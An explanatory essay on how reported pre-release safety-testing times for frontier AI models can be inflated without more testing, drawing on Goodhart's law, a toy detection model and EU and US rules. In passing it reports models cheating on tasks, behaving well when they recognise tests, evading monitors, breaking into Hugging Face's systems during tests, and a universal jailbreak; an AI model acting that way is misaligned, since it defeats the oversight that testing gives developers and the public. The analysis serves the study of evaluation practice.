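# How AI developers could inflate safety-testing times, and which other measures are harder to game

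## Testing before release and why its length is watched

Pre-deployment safety testing examines what harm an AI model could do, and how well its safeguards would prevent that harm, before the model goes on general release. The companies that develop frontier models, the most capable models of their day, do most of this testing themselves. They report the tests and the model's risks in a system card, a document published with the model. Since 2025, journalists, campaigners and the writers of industry standards have taken a particular interest in how many days the testing lasts, and some treat that figure as a sign of how seriously a company takes safety.

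### What testers look for, and who they are

Much of the testing checks for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a well-defended network or carry out AI research with little human help. A badly prompted model can look less capable than it is, so a large part of the job is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get the model to perform as well as it can. Other tests check whether a model tends to do harmful things without being asked, such as deceiving its users or deliberately doing badly on a test. Testers also attack the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse.

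According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company behind the Claude models uses the results of safety tests to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

Developers' own staff test models, and so do outside organisations called external evaluators. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named most of the well-known ones in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. SecureBio tests models' biological capabilities, and Irregular tests their hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute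 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also get early access to some models.

The developer largely sets the terms of outside testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them payment that never depends on the result. METR takes no payment but accepts model access and free usage. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a second version without guardrails, and the raw text of the model's reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

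In a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI announced such a programme with four organisations in November 2026, and several safety researchers told reporters that it fell well short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### From training run to release

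A developer trains a model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later stages turn it into a usable assistant, strengthen its reasoning and teach it to refuse certain requests. These stages all adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints. The weights at the end of all training are the final version, which is the version the public uses.

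Testing usually begins before that point. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey that outside assessors received early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and later the final launch candidates, the versions it expected to release. Even a late candidate can differ from the released model. In the same survey, Google DeepMind reported that the Gemini 3.1 Pro it released differed from the version it had tested by "very minor fine-tuning changes" (fine-tuning is a short round of further training), and that the summary in its model card had not mentioned them.

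Companies also use new models internally before release, often for weeks. External testing of GPT-5 ended only after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely, according to a comparison sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI has since tightened this process, and for GPT-6 Astra it reports an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The durations below still run to public release because that is the date outsiders can see.

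### Three ways to count the days

Suppose an evaluator receives an early checkpoint on 1 June and tests it for seven days. The developer keeps training the model, delivers the final version on 22 June and releases it on 29 June. The evaluator tests for three more days in that last week. The developer could then report at least three different figures for the length of testing, all of them correct.

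| Duration | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Access period | Calendar days from the evaluator's first access to any checkpoint until release | 28 days |
| Active testing time | Days or hours in which evaluators actually worked on the model | 10 days |
| Final-version time | The part of the access period in which evaluators had the final version | 7 days |

The remaining 18 days of the access period are idle time, when nobody tested. This episode could truthfully be described as four weeks of access by the company, or as one week with the finished model by a critic. A worried reader would probably most like to know how much work the evaluator did on the finished model. That was three days, the overlap of the last two rows.

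In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published access times for about a dozen models, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its output. Before the list, miclchen warns that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of evaluation, and that the checkpoint an evaluator receives may differ meaningfully from the released model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that any compulsory testing period could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or one "sufficiently similar" to the final one. The choice could easily change the total by weeks.

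### How the length of testing became news

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing, while the people testing the forthcoming o3 had days. In some cases they had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources blamed the pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

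Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with GPT-4's testing, who said testers found dangerous capabilities two months into the work. If that is right, a test lasting a few days might have missed them. The article also cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the 2024 launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run its tests.

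The story also raised two complaints that had little to do with the number of days. OpenAI had committed to testing specially fine-tuned versions of its models to see how far someone could misuse them, for instance for biological weapons, but the newspaper reported that it had done this only with older and less capable models. Some of the tests had also used checkpoints that OpenAI then trained further. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice" to release a model other than the one evaluated.

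OpenAI disputed this account, saying that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made it more efficient. It said that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning, but that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Windows Central also reports an assurance that OpenAI had tested the models for catastrophic risks and mitigated them.

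The headline comparison deserves some caution because the six months for GPT-4 seem to cover a whole testing programme, while the "days" for o3 are the time particular people had. METR spent three weeks testing o3 and a smaller related model, on the figures that miclchen collected, so some testers had longer than the newspaper's sources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 says that the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but not how long any of them had the model. The accounts of eight people still most naturally suggest a large fall in testing time, but its exact size is much less certain because nobody published the two figures on the same basis.

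### What outsiders read into the number

The contrast between six months and a few days spread because readers need no technical knowledge to grasp it. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) could convey it in a single sentence the same morning. Outsiders can sometimes calculate the testing time themselves, because the release date is public and some system cards and evaluators' reports give the day access began. Testing times are also easier to compare across companies than the tests themselves, since companies choose different tests and change them from model to model.

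The Future of Life Institute makes such a comparison by asking each company for the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before release, in five bands from under one week to over five weeks. In the late 2025 results, OpenAI was listed at two to three weeks, Google DeepMind at three to five, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, at more than five, though xAI did not name its evaluators. The institute's overall grades that winter put the companies in the reverse order, with a C+ for OpenAI, a C for Google DeepMind and a D for xAI. Those grades cover much besides external testing, so they do not prove the access figures wrong, but they suggest that the expert panel gave little weight to long access by itself. The institute also concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

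When testing times get shorter, outsiders mostly infer that testers are missing things, and that commercial pressure is the reason. The testers themselves often agree. Some told reporters in July 2026 that they now had days where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said both problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". If Chan is right, short testing periods result partly from evaluators' weak bargaining power, and extra days under the same usage limits would add less testing than they appear to.

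The testing of GPT-5.5 complicates the inference further. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that got around the safeguards in general, after only six hours of expert attack. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration for itself.

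### The case for shorter testing

Developers argue that fewer days need not mean less testing, and they are partly right. A team that has built an automated test can reuse it on the next model and run many copies at once. Preparation also helps. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI gave its assessors early checkpoints and a selection of its own results to help them prepare. For GPT-5.5, the UK institute saw prototypes of the safeguards and unpublished details of their design as part of a longer collaboration. METR did no separate evaluation of that model. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to an assessment the two were already running on a regular schedule. Much of this work would not be counted in any one model's access period.

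Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before any release. If he is right, early checkpoints are worth testing, so an early start to the access period is not evidence that the developer is padding it.

The efficiency argument is weaker at explaining how much time OpenAI saved. The company gave no figure for the saving in the reports of its reply. Automation also speeds up running tests more than interpreting them. METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR regarded neither figure as robust. Someone has to work out what such a result means, and faster computers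 do not obviously shorten that work. METR also thought that no traditional pre-release evaluation could settle the important question of whether models are learning to evade their monitors, because answering it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The length of testing before release, already reported in newspapers, now also appears in rules and company commitments. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Nobody appears to have documented a case of a developer deliberately stretching a testing period. But developers who know that others judge them by this number could raise it to look careful, with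 or without doing more testing.

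## Theory: how a reported period can grow while testing does not

A developer can report a longer testing period without lying or doing any more testing. The reported length depends mostly on when the developer starts counting and what happens during that time.

In an invented example, a developer shares checkpoint A with an outside evaluator on day 0, and the evaluator tests it on days 5 to 9. The evaluator then tests checkpoint B, a later and stronger version, on days 20 to 22. The final version arrives on day 26, the evaluator tests it that day and the next, and the developer releases it on day 28. The access period is 28 days. Active testing time is 10 days, with five spent on A, three on B and two on the final version. Final-version time is 2 days, and 18 days of the access period are idle. The June example earlier also had 28 days of access and 10 of testing, so a reader who saw only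 those two figures could not tell the releases apart, even though the evaluator in the June example had the finished model for a week.

### Five ways the period can overstate the testing

The reported period usually starts when an evaluator first gets access, so a developer can lengthen it by sharing a weak checkpoint early. If the developer in the example had sent out a cruder version two weeks before A, the access period would have been 42 days. This takes little extra work, because developers save checkpoints during training anyway and only have to host one where the evaluator can reach it and guard it against leaks. The developer runs a small risk that the evaluator finds something embarrassing in the half-trained model. The burden falls more on the evaluator, whose staff spend hours on a version nobody will use instead of on a better one.

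Many honest developers would leave the same record. Some would start early because evaluators need time to connect their tests to an unfamiliar model, and can find faults in their own software about as well on a weak checkpoint as on a strong one. Others would start early because, as Marius Hobbhahn argues, a model can do harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar case against relying on pre-release testing. To tell good practice from padding, a reader would need to know whether the evaluator used the early checkpoint and how much the model changed afterwards.

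Counting idle time is even easier, since the developer can quote the 28 days and leave out the 10 without changing anything it does. Idle days often have ordinary causes, such as weekends, evaluators with other work to finish, and lawyers who need to read a report. For GPT-5, miclchen records that METR received a first checkpoint four weeks before release, worked for three weeks and shared preliminary results six days before the launch. That one-week gap does not suggest that anybody was padding. Some idle time is even desirable. If an evaluator finds a flaw on day 9, the developer needs time to fix it, and launching the morning after the last test leaves almost none.

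A developer could also add up periods that overlap. Suppose checkpoint B arrived on day 20 and the evaluator kept access to every version until release. The evaluator then had A for 28 days, B for 8 and the final version for 2, for a total of 38 days of access in a 28-day period. A second evaluator on the same schedule would bring the total to 76. The developer's only risk is that someone checks the arithmetic. The same could be done with real records. By miclchen's figures, METR had one of OpenAI's o1 models for 12 days before its evaluations ended and another for 6, and both evaluations ended on the same day. Adding the two would give 18 days of access in a 12-day period.

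Adding evaluators' time together is sometimes right. If one specialist spends a week on biological risks while another spends a week on hacking, they have done two weeks of work, and many trades measure effort in person-days. But adding days of access is misleading because it can count time spent waiting. If two evaluators each spend two weeks waiting, the total is four weeks even though neither has tested anything.

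Low usage limits and missing tools reduce how much testing evaluators can do without changing the number of days. They also save the developer money, since running a frontier model is expensive. A month of access through a slow connection could easily contain less testing than a week through a fast one, so the usage caps that testers described to Axios matter as much as the shrinking number of days. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a setup guide for OpenAI's harness, the software that lets a model run commands and work through long coding tasks. Without something similar, an evaluator may spend its first days working out how to get decent performance from the model, and those days still count toward the reported testing period.

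Extra days also don't help an evaluator that is short of money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. Details of a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Developers can have strong, innocent reasons for restricting access. Computing power may be scarce before a launch, and limits can also be a safety measure. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety tests. After such an incident, a careful developer might well cut off internet access during testing, even though the tests would then reveal less about what the model could do.

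Holding a finished model until a target date is the expensive method, because the developer loses sales every day it waits and a rival may release first. Companies seem to resist such delays. According to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026), the draft of a June 2026 US executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release, and technology companies pushed for 14. The companies may have objected to the oversight as well as the delay, so these figures do not cleanly measure the cost of waiting. Still, they make it hard to believe that a company would hold back a valuable model for a month just to improve a statistic.

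Developers can also have better reasons to delay releasing a finished model. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), settled on government access for up to 30 days before the developer shares a model with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), but a company that took part could still show a long gap between finishing a model and releasing it. A company that feared what its model might do could show the same gap. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026).

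### A toy model of what the days are worth

A toy model can put rough numbers on the difference between access and testing. All its inputs are invented, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages. Suppose the AI model has one serious flaw, and every effective hour of testing has the same small chance of finding it. The chance that testers find it at some point is then

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − exp(−k × effective hours)

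The exponential gives the chance that testers miss the flaw, which shrinks by the same proportion with each effective hour. With k = 0.02, testers have about a 2% chance of finding the flaw in the first effective hour and need 50 effective hours on average to find it. An hour on an early checkpoint is worth less than an hour on the final version, because some of what testers learn will no longer apply to the final version. The toy model therefore counts an hour on checkpoint A as 0.3 effective hours, on checkpoint B as 0.7 and on the final version as 1.

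With eight-hour days, the five days on A give 12 effective hours, the three days on B give 16.8 and the two days on the final version give 16. The total is 44.8 effective hours, which gives a 59% chance of finding the flaw. The table shows what happens when the developer or the evaluator changes something.

| Change to the example | Access period | Active testing time | Final-version time | Effective hours | Chance of finding the flaw |
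|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | 10 days | 2 days | 44.8 | 59% |
| The developer shares checkpoint A 28 days earlier, with no extra tests | 56 days | 10 days | 2 days | 44.8 | 59% |
| The developer holds the final version for 28 idle days | 56 days | 10 days | 30 days | 44.8 | 59% |
| The evaluator tests the final version for two more days | 30 days | 12 days | 4 days | 60.8 | 70% |
| Usage limits halve what testers achieve in an hour | 28 days | 10 days | 2 days | 22.4 | 36% |
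| The final version arrives on day 18 and gets all ten days of testing | 28 days | 10 days | 10 days | 80 | 80% |

Doubling the access period with idle days does not raise the chance of finding the flaw, while two more days on the final version raise it by 11 percentage points. The evaluator would need nearly seven extra days on checkpoint A to get the same increase. Usage limits greatly reduce the chance of finding the flaw without changing any of the three durations. Asking for final-version time may not solve the problem, because a developer that is able to wait can inflate that figure too, from 2 days to 30 in the third row.

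The weights matter a lot, and the right ones depend on when the flaw arose. If the last round of training introduced it, tests on A and B could not have found it, so only the 16 hours on the final version count and the chance of finding it falls to 27%. Two more days of testing the final version would raise that chance to 47%. But if the flaw dates from the first stage of training and never changes, an hour on A is as useful as an hour on any other version, and the original ten days give an 80% chance. Testing early checkpoints is therefore much more useful for some risks than for others. For example, a model's knowledge of biology probably changes less in the last weeks of training than how readily it shares that knowledge.

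Real testers tend to find the easy flaws first, so later hours are worth less than the toy model's constant k implies, although testers also get better as they learn how a model behaves. Some flaws may be almost impossible to find by testing. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then k for that behaviour is close to zero and even a full month of testing would find little. The toy model is unfair to developers mainly because it gives no credit for days they spend fixing flaws rather than testing.

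### Why a watched number loses its meaning

Economists and social scientists have long suspected that a number becomes less informative once people act on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a talk on the new doctrine of monetary targeting at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He had noticed that the relationships between money and the wider economy seemed to break down worst for the measures that officials had chosen as targets. He suggested that a pattern seen in past statistics would probably break down once officials relied on it to control something. Goodhart described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but it became known as Goodhart's law.

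The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. His version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that heavy use of an indicator tempts people to corrupt it and also distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was Chicago, where people distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate precautions and trusted the census despite very few. Votes had long decided who got jobs and power, while the census had decided little until recently. By the same reasoning, access periods from before 2025 may be more reliable than newer ones, because hardly anyone paid attention to them then.

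The second half of Campbell's law, that using a measure to make decisions distorts the process being measured, is the more worrying half for AI testing. A developer that arranges its tests to lengthen the reported period may end up with worse tests as well as a misleading number.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the audit of British universities. According to the abstract, the audits dealt less with students' education than with the provision that institutions made for it. Access periods have much the same weakness, since they measure the time a developer provides for testing rather than the testing itself.

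### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These sayings do not explain how the measure fails, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. They call the real goal G and the measure that stands in for it M. For AI testing, G could be the amount of useful testing and M the reported number of days.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so choosing the highest M partly selects for noise. Suppose developers average 14 days' worth of useful testing, and accidents such as holidays and different ways of counting cause half of the variation in what they report. If useful testing and the noise both follow bell curves, the best guess for a developer that reports 28 days is 21 days' worth of useful testing, halfway back to the average, even though nobody has cheated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as apparently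 the easiest variant to beat, because a reader who knows how noisy the number is can discount it.

In the extremal variant, the link between M and G holds only within the usual range. An evaluator with four days probably does more testing than one with two, since both are short of time and will use all of it. An evaluator with 90 days may run out of staff or money long before the time is up. A reader who had learned from short periods that more days mean more testing would then badly overestimate how much testing was done in the 90 days. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than simple noise, because the change can come with little or no warning.

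The causal variant arises when someone changes a measure's value but this does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches them nothing. A regulator could make a comparable mistake in good faith. If care leads some developers both to allow long access and to test thoroughly, a law requiring long access from everyone would lengthen careless developers' access periods without making those developers careful. The length of access would then no longer distinguish the two groups.

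The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story from colonial India, which they say may be a legend. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In their model, the reward adds M to the other party's goals. That party then looks for a cause of M that the regulator overlooked, and changes it. Public credit for long testing could affect a developer in the same way, and the overlooked cause could be the date it shares its first checkpoint. The methods that add days to the reported figure all fit this description when a developer uses them on purpose. Low usage limits do not, because they reduce G and leave M unchanged. Days that a developer adds for innocent reasons are noise in M, so dates alone rarely show which mechanism is at work.

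*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this four-way division, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force here. Adding up overlapping periods and holding back a finished model are both adversarial if done for show, but a reader can correct for the first by checking the dates, while the second is a costly business decision that can't be detected by arithmetic.

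*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Adding idle days is an example of the weak form, because the chance of finding the flaw in the toy model stays at 59%. The strong form could occur if the evaluator has only ten days for testing and the developer shares checkpoint A a week earlier to lengthen the access period. If the evaluator then spends seven days on A, three on B and none on the final version, the access period rises from 28 days to 35, but effective hours fall from 44.8 to 33.6 and the chance of finding the flaw falls from 59% to 49%.

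El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of chasing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are fairly common, the highest scores tend to come from the gap rather than the goal, and chasing the measure can set back the goal. The proof does not mention testing times, but it gives a reason to be more suspicious of calendar days, which a developer can add almost without limit, than of hours of work, which an evaluator's staff and budget restrict.

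### When effort moves to the measured task

Economists have a theory of why people respond to measures as they do, which Goodhart's law does not include. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and divides effort between several tasks. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher has a reason to neglect what they don't measure.

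The same model applies quite naturally to a developer, with the public as the principal and reputation in place of pay. Let t₁ be the effort that the developer puts into a long access period, and t₂ the effort it puts into good testing, such as better tools for evaluators or an earlier final version. The public sees only

x = t₁ + noise

and gives the developer credit of α for each unit of x. Both kinds of effort cost the developer something, and both may be worth something to the public. If the developer does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward reduces to

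α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the public of one more unit of effort on length, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on quality. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the developer's costs, is the amount of effort on quality that the developer drops for each unit it adds on length. The public should therefore take the direct value of effort on length and subtract the value of the effort on quality that it displaces.

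As an invented example, let B₁ be 1, B₂ be 3 and the ratio be one half. The best reward is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the public would do better to discourage long periods than to praise them. But nobody is likely to penalise a company for generous access, and a developer could avoid the penalty by reporting fewer days. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent that can freely lower its measured performance may be best left with no incentive, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

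They apply the same reasoning to home renovation contracts, which rarely include a bonus for finishing on time even though delays are common and miserable. They argue that this is because a homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. In their model, the contractor has a single stock of attention to divide, and the job is worth nothing without the part that nobody can measure. Any bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's attention to the schedule, so a flat fee is better. A contractor on a flat fee still does decent work, because they assume that people like to work up to a point. Developers have a somewhat similar motive to test without public credit, since a dangerous flaw can do great damage to their business. Praise for long testing periods could draw effort away from testing they would have done anyway.

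The conclusion changes if work on one task makes the other easier. C₁₂ is then negative, and the formula gives a larger reward than B₁ alone. Early access may well have this effect, because an evaluator that has set up its tests on a weak checkpoint can work faster on the final version. The case against rewarding long periods therefore depends on whether early access mostly prepares evaluators for the final version or mostly uses up their time. The theory does not settle this, and the answer probably differs between an evaluator with spare staff and one that is already turning work away.

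Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that where performance is hard to measure, employers often restrict what people may do instead of rewarding what they achieve. For AI testing, that would favour forbidding further training after the last test over giving public credit for a long access period.

### When padding would pay

These ideas predict that a developer that wanted to look careful would start with the easiest methods, quoting the access period and sharing checkpoints early, and would turn to holding back a finished model only much later. Across several releases, access periods would then grow faster than active testing time.

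The highest of the Future of Life Institute's access bands begins at five weeks, so extending a testing period from 34 days to 36 moves a company into it, while extending one from 26 to 28 doesn't change its band. If companies care about the bands, an unusual number of reported periods should fall just above the boundaries. Honest developers who plan around a standard would cause some bunching too, so this pattern would suggest that companies pay attention to the number, but it wouldn't prove padding.

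Whether padding pays is roughly a matter of comparing gains with risks. Let r be the credit for each extra reported day, c the cost of producing it, d the number of days added, p the chance of exposure and L the damage that exposure would do. Padding pays if

(r − c) × d > p × L

Suppose a developer adds 14 days, each of which gains it one unit of credit but loses it 0.2 units, and exposure would lose it 100 units. The net gain is 11.2 units, so padding stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes about 11%. Holding a finished model is much less attractive, and if each day of delay loses the developer more than the credit it brings, it is never worthwhile, however small the chance of exposure.

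The credit may be small, since xAI received a D in the Future of Life Institute's grading despite its long access. Other audiences might be easier to persuade. Tech Times suggests that companies that cooperate with government testing could gain credibility with banks, defence contractors and operators of essential systems. A company that sells to those customers would have more reason to care how its testing looks, although a reputation for cooperating is not quite the same as one for long testing.

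The chance of exposure depends mostly on evaluators, because they know how many days they worked. But confidentiality agreements and the need to stay on good terms with developers give them reasons to keep quiet. A developer that trusted its evaluators to say nothing might consider p close to zero. If evaluators routinely published their own dates, the easy ways to inflate the reported period would lose most of their appeal, since anyone could compare those dates with the developer's.

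Developers also have strong reasons to shorten testing. Testers' complaints to Axios about shrinking access are fairly good evidence that, in mid-2026, the pressure to release quickly was stronger than the desire to report long testing periods. They are weaker evidence that developers avoid the easiest ways to inflate the reported period, because those do not delay a release. A company in a hurry can cut testing to three days and still mention that evaluators first saw a checkpoint a month earlier.

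### What the theory cannot show

These theories do not show that any real developer has padded a testing period. Goodhart's law does not specify how quickly a measure becomes unreliable, so we cannot use it to determine whether two years of public attention are enough to make reported testing time unreliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has one principal with one clear objective, but a developer faces customers, governments, journalists and its own staff, some of whom would be angrier about padding than others would be pleased by a long reported period.

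The larger difficulty is that the signs of each method also have innocent explanations, which weaken the evidence. Suppose that one developer in ten pads its testing periods, and that 80% of those who pad leave a long idle gap in the record, as do 40% of honest developers. Out of 100 developers, 8 who pad and 36 honest ones would have a gap. Finding a gap would therefore raise the probability of padding from 10% to about 18% (8 in 44), and the developer would still be much more likely to be honest.

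An unexplained long gap would be stronger evidence of padding if honest developers usually gave a believable reason for theirs. If only 5% of honest developers left a long gap unexplained, the chance of padding given an unexplained gap would be 64%. This assumes that developers who pad could not easily invent a reason, which is more plausible when the evaluator also has to confirm it.

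## What the written rules count as testing time

Gaps in a testing record would be easier to interpret if developers had agreed beforehand which days count. Two documents from 2025 recommend a number of business days for testing. Three texts from November 2026 set or propose a number of days that a developer must wait before using a new model in certain ways. What each number measures depends on when the count starts, when it stops, which version of the model it covers, and whether days without testing count. Only one of the five texts, a proposal in a blog post, is clear on all four points.

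### Twenty business days

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary and meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and people losing control of a model.

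Under Appendix 3.4, companies that sign the code promise their evaluation teams "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations". The amount of time depends on the risk and the evaluation method, including how new the method is. As an example, the code calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

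The 20-day figure is an example, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test. But the code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. A company that routinely allowed ten days would struggle to justify it, because under the code 20 days are necessary in most cases.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, contains a similar sentence, which miclchen quotes. It states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to get through the stages of an evaluation when "assessing substantially novel systems". This is weaker than the European wording because it uses "often" rather than "most" and applies only to substantially new systems. A developer with a small update to an old model could allow much less time without contradicting it.

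Both sentences cover more than running tests. Suppose an evaluator spends five days adapting its tests to a new model, three days debugging them, six days running them and six days interpreting the results. That adds up to 20 business days of work, but the developer's usage logs would show activity only on the nine days spent debugging and running tests. A long access period with little recorded use is therefore weaker evidence of padding than it first appears, at least if the evaluator can say what its staff were doing.

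Appendix 3.5 also requires companies to bring in independent outside evaluators and give them adequate time on the same terms. It allows two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm. A new frontier model would rarely qualify, since higher scores are usually the reason for releasing it.

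The other exception applies when a company looks early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. One acceptable way to look is to keep a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. So a company could truthfully mention 20 business days in connection with outside evaluation even if no outside evaluator had used the model.

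### Waiting periods with another purpose

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve later models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This wait is not a testing period. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called the wait an experiment and said it may grow longer.

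The commitment is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once. The commitment doesn't require anyone to test the model on any of the 14 days, so it would be unfair to accuse Anthropic of padding because some of them pass without a test. A journalist who called the period "two weeks of safety testing" would be wrong, and Anthropic has not described it that way.

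Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. His essay lists "testing and auditing" and "speed limits" as separate principles among its five for a law. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, describes the testing principle as mandatory tests by the government or licensed outside parties, with the power to block both releases and internal training. Parekh places the waiting period only under the speed limit. Congress could therefore require a 60-day wait without specifying how long anyone must test.

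In annawang's proposal, by contrast, the wait is meant for testing. A developer would file a new checkpoint's weight hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor, and could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days after the filing. Lawmakers would start with 10 days and might later raise the wait to as many as 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, for example when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task. The post also mentions a much stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which only AI models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

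The US executive order of June 2026 also gives a figure, 30 days of government access, but that is a maximum. A developer cannot fall short of a maximum, so it would not need to overstate its testing time to comply.

### When the count starts and stops

Under the EU Code, the time companies give evaluation teams covers designing the tests, and a team can do much of that before it has the model. If a team prepared for eight business days and then had the model for 12, the company could argue that it had provided 20. Most readers would probably count from first access, which is where published figures usually start, but the text supports either reading.

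The drafters defined the deadlines for reporting incidents more exactly. A company must report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and in a death within ten days. These periods have a definite first day because regulators need to know when a company is late. The 20-day testing period has no definite first day, which suggests that the drafters meant it as advice about a reasonable workload rather than as a deadline or a score.

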